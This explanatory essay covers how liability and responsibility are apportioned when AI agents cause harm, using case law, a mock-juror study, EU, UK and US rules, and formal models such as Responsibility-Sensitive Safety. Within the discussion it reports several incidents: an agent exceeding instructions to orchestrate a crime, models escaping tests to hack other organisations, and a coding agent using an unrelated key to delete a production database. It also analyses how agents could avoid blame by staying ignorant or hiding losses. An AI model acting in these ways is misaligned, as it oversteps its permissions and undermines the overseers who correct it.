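A party can owe money for a harm without having done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when an employee's negligence on the job harms someone, however carefully the employer chose and trained that employee. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California defended strict liability in 1944 on grounds that have little to do with blame. He argued that a manufacturer, unlike an injured customer, can insure against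 the risk and spread the cost among the public.

Vicarious liability can also make an employer liable for an employee's share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, above which a victim can recover the whole award from one defendant.

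If courts treated firm A's agent like an employee, firm A would owe the agent's entire share, whether or not a machine can bear blame. Schneier (2026) argues for this approach in *AI and Liability*, saying that companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with AI systems whose mistakes cost them nothing. He cites two cases in support. In the first, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later withdrew. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the passenger won. In the second, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts themselves.

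Both cases concern what a company's software told the public, so they offer less guidance about an agent that approves a bad payment. Even if a court compared the agent to an employee, it would still have to decide what a careful AI agent would have done, because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong.

Blame without liability is just as common. A careless firm may be insolvent, its contract may cap what it owes, the victim may sue too late, or the law may not compensate that kind of loss. The gap between blame and liability can be wider in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal. The agent goes beyond its instructions and hires people online, each of whom unknowingly carries out part of a crime. The user and the workers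 intended nothing illegal, and the law doesn't recognise intent in software, so there may be nobody to convict. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers who ignore commonly known risks, and for developers in cases of public harm.

### Collecting the $900,000

Suppose a court assigns a third of the fault to each of the three firms and none to the payer. Firm C is insolvent. How much the payer recovers depends on which of two rules applies.

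Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share:

1. Multiply the loss by each firm's share, which gives $300,000 per firm.
2. Collect each amount from the firm that owes it.

Firm C can't pay, so the payer recovers $600,000 and bears the other $300,000 itself.

Under joint and several liability, the payer can recover the whole loss from any liable firm:

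1. Choose one or more of the liable firms.
2. Collect from them until the total reaches $900,000.

The payer can therefore recover everything from firm A alone. Firm A may then seek contribution, which means asking the other liable firms to reimburse it for their shares. Firm C's $300,000 is still missing, and someone has to absorb it. American courts and statutes usually divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault:

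new share = old share / (1 − the insolvent party's share)

Firms A and B each go from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so firm B owes firm A $450,000.

| Rule | Payer recovers | Firm A finally pays | Firm B finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, firm C's share divided | $900,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint and several, firm C's share left with firm A | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |

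The method of dividing the shortfall matters more when the parties' shares are unequal. In a 1983 case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent parties had shares of 10% and 40%. A California court rejected an equal split of the shortfall and raised their shares to 20% and 80%. On a $900,000 loss, the less careless party would pay $180,000 under the court's method and $315,000 under an equal split.

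Joint and several liability protects an innocent payer from a defendant's insolvency by shifting the risk to the other defendants. This seems fair when they were all seriously careless, but a rich company with 1% of the fault may have to pay for everyone. Many US states compromise by applying the rule only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. None of the three firms reaches 51%, so under a 51% threshold the payer would again recover only $600,000.

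The payer's own fault can reduce the award too. Suppose the payer ignored a warning about the order and bears 10% of the fault, which leaves 30% for each firm. Comparative negligence deducts the victim's share of the fault, so the payer could recover $810,000 with joint and several liability, or $540,000 with several liability. A few states still use contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

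### Damage that comes in stages

These procedures take the shares as given. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez use the Shapley value to calculate the shares when several wrongs follow one another and each adds to the damage. They set the value of a group of wrongdoers at the damage its members would have caused by themselves. If each new loss could not have occurred without all the earlier wrongs, the calculation reduces to splitting that loss equally among the party that added it and everyone who acted before.

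Suppose the payment case had happened in three stages. Firm A's agent approves one payment to the wrong account. Firm B's agent copies the wrong bank details into a second order. Firm C's officer then dismisses the bank's warning, and a third payment follows.

| Stage | Added loss | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | $300,000 | $300,000 | – | – |
| Second payment | $240,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | – |
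| Third payment | $360,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $540,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

Ferey and Dehez argue that this fits the two-step method in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A court first separates the damage into parts according to who caused each one, then divides each part according to responsibility. The shares in the second step need not be equal. If the court thought the officer's carelessness deserved twice the weight of each earlier mistake, it would divide the third loss into $90,000 for each of the two earlier mistakes and $180,000 for the officer's carelessness.

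The method assumes that the court can measure each added loss separately and that each loss depended on all the earlier wrongs. If firm B's agent would have made its mistake anyway, firm A should not be liable for the second payment. Firm A also pays the most partly because of what others did later, even if it could not have foreseen any of it. Courts often refuse to hold an early wrongdoer liable for later events that were too remote or surprising, but the unweighted formula does not account for this.

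In the original case, the three approvals together produced a single loss with no stages, so the Shapley value divides it into the equal thirds we started with.

### Losses that travel along a chain

Harm can also spread from one company to another. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026) model this for supply chains in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*. A shock forces one company to cancel a contract, the company that depended on that contract must cancel one of its own, and so on until the cancellations reach an end customer. Each company chooses which contract to cancel. The researchers seek a liability rule that leads companies acting in their own interest to choose the sequence of cancellations with the lowest total loss.

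The rule has to meet four axioms:

- Efficient implementation: the paths that self-interested companies choose are exactly the cheapest ones.
- Realised-loss dependence: liability depends only on losses that occurred, not on what other choices would have cost.
- Pairwise collusion-proofness: no company can change its choice in a way that makes any pair of companies better off.
- Scale invariance: roughly, measuring the losses in different units changes nothing.

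Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that only fixed-weight rules meet all four. Before any disruption, the companies agree on weights that add up to 1, and each later pays its weight times the total loss.

For example, suppose a manufacturer must cancel a delivery to either dealer 1 or dealer 2, and the dealer that loses its delivery must then let down a customer.

| Cancelled delivery | Dealer's loss | Customer's loss | Total |
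|---|---|---|---|
| To dealer 1 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| To dealer 2 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

If the manufacturer pays only for the dealer's loss, it will cancel dealer 1's delivery, which causes twice as much total damage as canceling dealer 2's. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest weighting each company by the number of possible paths it lies on, leaving out the final customer. The manufacturer is on both paths and each dealer is on one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These weights are also the Shapley value of a game based on counting paths. The manufacturer would now pay $300,000 for canceling dealer 1's delivery and $150,000 for canceling dealer 2's, so it cancels dealer 2's.

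Dealer 1 must then pay $75,000 although nobody cancelled its delivery and it did nothing wrong. Gudmundsson and colleagues regard this as solidarity. They prove that in some networks no rule can meet the first two axioms while charging only companies on the cancelled path. In their simulations, companies paid less on average than under a rule that charged each for its direct effects, and most were better off.

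This makes sense as a contract among firms that expect to do business for years, but it is hard to imagine a court imposing it on a company that never agreed to it. The model also assumes that the network is fixed, that everyone knows all the losses once the shock occurs, and that nobody caused the original shock. The model could suit AI agents that choose which orders to delay when a supplier fails. It doesn't help much with the careless helper that reported "no mismatch", because the weights don't account for carelessness.

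### How mock jurors moved the fault

In American trials, a jury usually sets each party's share of fault, and it can't assign any to an AI system because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *No One to Blame*, tested who is assigned that fault instead. They recruited 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judged two of four invented cases, in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and its deployer, the company that built and ran it.

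- Fake kidnapping: a fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband.
- Weight-loss plan: a man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and followed a friend's suggestion to fast.
- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploaded an author's novel, and the AI later reproduced long passages for other users.
- Data loss: a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

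Participants first learned that legally relevant fault requires a lack of care, a harm that would not have happened otherwise, and a foreseeable risk. They then judged each case three times:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They divided it again after learning that the AI system could not bear fault.
3. They divided it a third time after reading the liability rules, while a calculator showed what each answer would cost the deployer and the user.

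Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check for both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants did so in nearly 40% of the judgments about the manuscript and the lost data, where the deployer had helped cause the harm. They did so in 16% of the judgments about the fake kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, where the deployer had not helped cause the harm. Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

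Three participants who gave the same first answer about the manuscript show what could happen next. The last two columns show the results of applying the liability rules to their second answers, assuming the user has no money.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Recovered, several liability | Recovered, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – | – |
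| Participant 1, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant 2, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Participant 3, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to its deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third cut the deployer's share and moved fault to both the victim and the user.

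Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that moves to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share of fault. On this measure, fault leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. The second doesn't count it as leakage when everyone's share rises in proportion. On this measure, fault leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in ten and both in three.

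The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift fault away from the deployer, because the higher one depends on a disputed view of what the deployer owes. Even the lower figure may partly reflect ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list.

### Whether the rules changed the verdicts

For the third round, the researchers randomly assigned a third of participants to read only about gradual rules, under which a small change in fault changes the payment slightly. The others also read about one rule with a cliff, where a single percentage point can decide whether the victim gets nothing or the deployer owes everything. The researchers expected a cliff to push participants towards the side of it that favoured the victim.

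| Rule | Where the cliff is | Estimated shift towards the victim, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Deployer has at least 1% of the fault | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Contributory negligence | Victim has any fault | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | Victim has 50% or more | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability with a 51% threshold | Deployer has at least 51% | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

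None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, but together they gave a shift of 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who had read about a cliff crossed it in only ten of 258 judgments, compared with three of 131 for those who had not. Nine of the ten crossings favoured the victim.

The participants who crossed the threshold never mentioned the money when explaining their new answers. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

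Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. They infer from the experiment that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent deployer at fault just so the victim gets paid. That is somewhat reassuring, but participants saw the plain version of the rule only in the two cases where the deployer had not contributed to the harm. The experiment doesn't show what jurors would do with weak evidence against a rich company, and participants decided without hearing from lawyers or other jurors.

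### The law on harm by AI agents

The most detailed rules now come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which revises EU product liability law and treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text, summarised in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), had "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier.

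A manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and this caused the harm, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to go on learning after its release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
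- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes whichever element is hard to prove, once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The first may help claimants less than it appears to, because a company that never kept logs has none to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

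Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the defect came from software under their control or from a missing safety update. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. This defence could be important for AI agents that fail in ways nobody anticipated.

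If several companies are liable, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and national law governs contribution among them. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes, but the victim's own fault may. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

None of this would help the company that lost $900,000, because the European Union allows only natural persons to claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, or the loss of private data. A person might have a claim if an AI agent deleted their family photographs. A company that sent money to the wrong account would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but AIhub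 reports that the proposal has been withdrawn.

British regulators have concentrated on existing duties. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued a joint statement. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the members set out what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026). The financial regulator reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Firm C therefore could not defend itself to its regulator by blaming an agent, but this doesn't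 settle how much it owes the payer.

American law is less settled, and recent incidents have made the question of liability urgent. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. After running into a login problem, the agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility will fall on the people who gave such systems their instructions and authority. He notes that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

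The Trump administration prefers to keep AI companies careful through lawsuits rather than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains why this may not work. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet nobody would be liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found important gaps in December, especially for model developers.

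Two proposals in Congress differ on when developers would be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Weil worries about cases where a careful developer's model does something nobody expected. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the victim would have no claim against that developer. Trahan's draft would allow the claim, but it would also make developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

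Colorado has already passed a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In state discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, it divides fault between developers and deployers but gives no formula for working out their relative fault.

### What a program can settle

Much of this law is easy to turn into code. Given the shares, a program can deduct the victim's fault, check a threshold, divide an insolvent firm's share and apply a cap. For example, if firm A's contract limited its liability to $100,000, the payer would recover $400,000 under several liability. A program can also record which presumptions apply and whether a deadline has passed. But each step depends on a judgment that somebody has to make first.

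| A program can calculate | A court has to decide |
|---|---|
| What each party owes, given its share | How careless each party was |
| The deduction for the victim's fault | Whether a reasonable person would have acted as the victim did |
| A division of each added loss | Whether the first wrongdoer could have foreseen the later ones |
| The effect of a presumption | Whether proof was "excessively" difficult |
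| Whether three years have passed | When the victim should have known about the harm |

Registered duties and liability firebreaks can settle some of this in advance, but neither helps much when the parties never agreed on anything. Courts also consider policy, such as who can insure against a risk, and Traynor argued for strict liability on such grounds.

The disputed step is setting each party's share of the fault, and people are not very consistent at it. In the mock-juror study, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. A party that looked worse than another on these answers received at least as much fault in 84% of the comparisons. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Some of the differences may reflect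 facts the questions missed, but the results suggest people are better at ranking fault than at putting a percentage on it.

A formula would give the same result whenever the inputs were the same. Companies could predict what they would owe, insurers could price the risk, and more cases might settle without a trial. The parties could also challenge each input separately, whereas a jury doesn't have to explain why it assigned one of them 51% of the fault.

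The main objection is that choosing a formula already decides much of the case. With all three approvals, nobody owes anything under the but-for test, while each firm owes $300,000 under the Shapley value. If the calculation also included the company that runs the approval process, each firm might owe only half as much. Nobody can prove mathematically which result is just. Companies that know the formula in advance can also organize their work so that they owe less, for instance by adding careless reviewers.

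These objections are weaker when businesses choose the formula together. Firms A, B and C could have agreed on equal thirds, or on weights that reflect what each charges for its reviews, before anyone knew who would gain. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car has not agreed to any formula, so in her case a court should treat a calculated share as at most a starting point, which it can depart from if it gives reasons.

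## AI systems that take their own responsibility into account

An AI agent could take a definition of responsibility into account when planning, much as a company could with a liability formula. Before acting, the agent could work out which plans might leave it responsible for a bad outcome and avoid them. Researchers hope this would make AI agents safer, but an agent could get better at avoiding blame without getting better at preventing harm.

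### Active and passive responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, begin with two ways in which a party can be responsible for an outcome that has occurred:

- Active responsibility: given the party's plan, the outcome would have occurred whatever the others did, although it was not inevitable from the start.
- Passive responsibility: given what the others did, the party could have prevented the outcome by following a different plan.

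Passive responsibility is the but-for test applied to a whole plan. It is easier to incur than counterfactual responsibility, because an alternative plan only has to prevent the outcome given what the others actually did.

A party uses these definitions in advance by considering every situation it might be in and everything the others might do. It "anticipates" responsibility under a plan if it would be responsible in at least one of these cases.

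In their example, a car approaching a junction has information that another vehicle is nearby, but not whether that vehicle has already crossed. In each of two time steps, a vehicle can move or stay. The vehicles collide if neither has crossed and both move in the same step.

| The car's plan | Could it be responsible for a collision? | Could it be responsible for failing to cross? |
|---|---|---|
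| Move in the first step | Yes, passively | Yes, passively |
| Wait, then move | Yes, passively | Yes, passively |
| Never move | No | Yes, actively |

If both vehicles move in the first step, each is passively responsible for the collision because it could have waited. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could have waited too. Only staying put rules out responsibility for a collision, but then the vehicle guarantees that it won't cross.

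Anticipating responsibility can help even where assigning it afterwards fails. Parker and colleagues describe three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. None of the men is actively or passively responsible, and neither is any of the three reviewers who approved the bad payment. But a reviewer who knows about the fault and plans to approve must consider that exactly one colleague might object, in which case her approval would let the payment through. Objecting carries no such risk, because if the payment still goes through, both colleagues approved it and her vote could not have stopped it. Three reviewers who each avoided anticipated passive responsibility would therefore all object.

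By a general theorem, an avoidable outcome won't occur if every party follows a plan that rules out passive responsibility for it, even if the parties can't communicate. Suppose every party follows such a plan and the outcome still occurs. Then some group's plans were enough to guarantee it, but would not have been enough without one particular member's plan. The parties outside the group could therefore have acted in a way that left that member able to prevent the outcome. So that member's plan did not rule out passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

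The paper also proves that a party always has a plan under which it doesn't anticipate knowingly incurring active responsibility, and suggests that this could help build provably safe agents. The guarantee is weak because three careless reviewers would satisfy it, since no single approval made the loss certain.

### When a party has an excuse

Often no plan rules out passive responsibility. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, describe a robot looking after a plant that may also get rained on. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once, and the robot waters it in the morning before it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, because the rain alone would have given the plant enough water. But it has an excuse, because if the day had been dry, the plant would have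 needed the robot to water it.

A party has no excuse for a bad outcome if another strategy would have prevented it and done at least as well in every other possible case. If a plant needs water at least once, a robot that never waters it has no excuse on a dry day, because watering always works. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a party rules out "inexcusable" responsibility exactly when its strategy is best-effort, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. A best-effort strategy always exists, so a party can always avoid inexcusable responsibility.

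Most agents have several goals, which may conflict. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, consider a robot that cleans a shopping centre. If it could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, it would be odd to hold it responsible for both failures together. They therefore hold a party responsible for a set of failures only if it could have avoided all of them at once. They also show that the strategies that minimise both forms of anticipated responsibility are the undominated ones that minimise regret. Regret is how far the result falls short of the best the party could have achieved, given what others did. If avoiding a collision ranks above crossing, the car at the junction minimises regret by never moving.

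### The cost of looking ahead

Deciding whether a party anticipates passive responsibility is NP-complete for fixed plans like those at the junction. Parker and colleagues outline a way to do it with existing planning software but leave a full implementation to future work. The software runs two copies of the scene in parallel and makes everyone except that party act identically in both. The party anticipates passive responsibility if the software can find a case where the party's intended plan leads to the bad outcome in one copy and a different plan avoids it in the other.

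Strategies that react to events are much harder to check. The time needed to check whether a party anticipates inexcusable responsibility grows only polynomially with the size of the strategy, but it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas describing the outcome and the environment. For example, a running time of 2^(2^n) rises from about 4 billion steps when n is 5 to about 18 billion billion when n is 6. A car in traffic has little time for such a check, although these are worst cases and short descriptions may be manageable.

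### Rules for a blameless car

It takes less computation to decide in advance how a blameless driver behaves and then check a car against those rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

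The best-known part is a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time, then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking it must expect from the front car.

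Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car travels 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres before it stops and the front car travels 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If the rear car is a robotic car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

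When the distance becomes unsafe, each car must make a "proper response", which for the rear car means braking at a rate of at least b after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, there are no collisions. Two cars can collide only after the gap between them becomes unsafe, and the proper response then keeps them apart until the gap is safe again. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars following one another, using a theorem-proving program.

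Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assigns blame for a crash to whoever broke the rules, since a crash requires somebody to have broken them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes attributing liability as one of the first applications of RSS, and treats compliance as strong evidence that a driver acted responsibly.

A car can therefore crash without being to blame. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 instead of 8 and stops in 20 metres. A rear car that did the minimum would need 61.5 metres to stop but have only 56.5, so it would hit the front car, and the front car would be to blame. If a regulator had set B at 10, the same gap would have been unsafe from the start, and the rear car would have been to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, so regulators would also decide in advance who is at fault in such crashes.

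RSS partly remedies this by requiring a car to take evasive action once another car has broken the rules, if it can do so without causing another accident. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page says a car should veer out of its lane if necessary. In the example, the rear car would have to brake harder if that would prevent the crash. But a car that could avoid hitting a pedestrian only by scraping a parked van would have no duty to swerve, because the scrape would be another accident. In a simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a pedestrian and a car collided even though a subset of the RSS rules classed the behaviour under test as proper at every step.

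RSS influenced IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* lists RSS among the research behind the standard, which the working group presented to United Nations, American and Chinese officials. According to IEEE (2022), the standard sets a minimum list of assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in their safety models. It covers what a car may expect of other road users but does not address who is to blame after a crash. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, including Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox but not Mobileye, and reports an amendment in May 2026 that added scenarios and types of road user.

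### Sharing the effort of avoiding harm

RSS can also blame a car that departs from the rules to help someone. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes measuring how far each party's movement reduces the options open to others. Developers could then use the measure to train "responsibility-aware" controllers, which learn how much each robot should do to keep a shared space safe, but this is so far only a proposal.

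Learned shares would need to agree with one another. Suppose two robots must slow down by a combined 1 metre per second to avoid a collision. If each has learned that its share is 0.4, they slow down by only 0.8 metres per second and collide, although each did what it treated as its part.

Mu and Najib let the two cars in the snow choose how often to brake. Each car maximises its reward minus ten times its degree of responsibility for a crash. Mu and Najib report a stable result, where neither car gains by changing its strategy alone, when the cars brake with probabilities of only 0.42 and 0.625. However, their crash formula for this example leaves out the case where neither car brakes. If we include every kind of crash and keep their rewards, the stable result is that the first car always brakes and the second never does. The second car gets a higher reward by not braking, and its degree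 of responsibility is only 0.08 because the first car will probably stop. The chance of a crash is 20%, compared with 12% if both braked. The penalty would have to be more than 24 times the degree of responsibility before the second car braked.

### Staying ignorant, doing nothing and passing the task on

Under the blame formula, a reviewer can benefit from not looking at an order. Whether an agent has the same incentive here depends on the definition. A car that avoids passive responsibility has a reason to look at the junction, because it could move safely if it saw that the other vehicle had crossed. But a robot that relies on an excuse for watering the plant in the morning is better off without the forecast, because it would have no excuse if it knew it would rain that evening.

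A designer could remove this excuse by listing "check the forecast" among the robot's options, but this works only if the check is always right. Suppose an AI agent decides alone whether to pay an order, and both paying a faulty order and rejecting a valid one count as bad. If comparing the order with the invoice always gave the right answer, the agent would have no excuse for skipping the comparison. If the comparison failed even once in a million orders, approving orders without comparing them would be excusable, because it would give a better result in that one case. Passing every order to an overworked officer would also be excusable, since she might be right when the comparison was wrong. Under the definition, one possible case is enough for an excuse, however unlikely it is.

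Jiang and Naumov partly address the problem of avoiding responsibility by passing a task on. If a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone, the chair is responsible for the gap. Their approach covers a party that never assigns a task, but not one that assigns it to somebody with no time to do it.

Doing nothing is the simplest way to avoid causing a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid being surrounded by others only by staying in the parking lot, so they require the rules to permit normal driving. A designer of any AI agent can count an unfinished task as a bad outcome too, but then, as at the junction, there may be no blame-free plan.

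### What to penalise instead

Harm can also occur when every party has an excuse. If both vehicles at the junction want to cross safely and both move in the first step, each could have avoided the crash by waiting. But waiting would have failed if the other had waited too, so neither is inexcusably responsible. A priority rule would solve this problem. Where no such rule exists, a developer could penalise AI agents for the harm itself, or for contributing to it.

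Parker and colleagues define contributive responsibility much like the NESS test, so all three reviewers bear it. They show that anticipating contributive responsibility is equivalent to anticipating passive responsibility, so the difference between the two doesn't affect an agent planning ahead. It does matter if a developer penalises agents after each failure. Suppose the three reviewers are all AI agents, and objecting costs $200. The table shows what one of them pays if the other two approve the bad payment.

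| What the developer penalises | Cost of approving | Cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Passive responsibility | $0 | $200 |
| The whole loss, charged to every agent | $900,000 | $900,200 |
| Contribution, divided among the contributors | $300,000 | $200 |

Charging every agent for the outcome gives an agent no reason to object if it is certain its colleagues will approve, because its objection would change nothing. Penalising the group's blame has the same weakness unless the agents can coordinate. A little uncertainty fixes this. An objection is worth $200 if the agent thinks each colleague has more than about a one-in-9,000 chance of objecting. Penalising contribution works even without uncertainty, but it would also encourage agents to object to everything unless the developer penalised wrongful objections.

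Penalising the agent for the outcome is the better remedy for ignorance, inaction and passing the task on, because the penalty applies whatever the agent knew and whoever acted last. A developer could combine the two penalties. But if the agent is penalised for every loss the developer detects, it also gains by making losses harder to detect, so someone other than the agent should keep the records.
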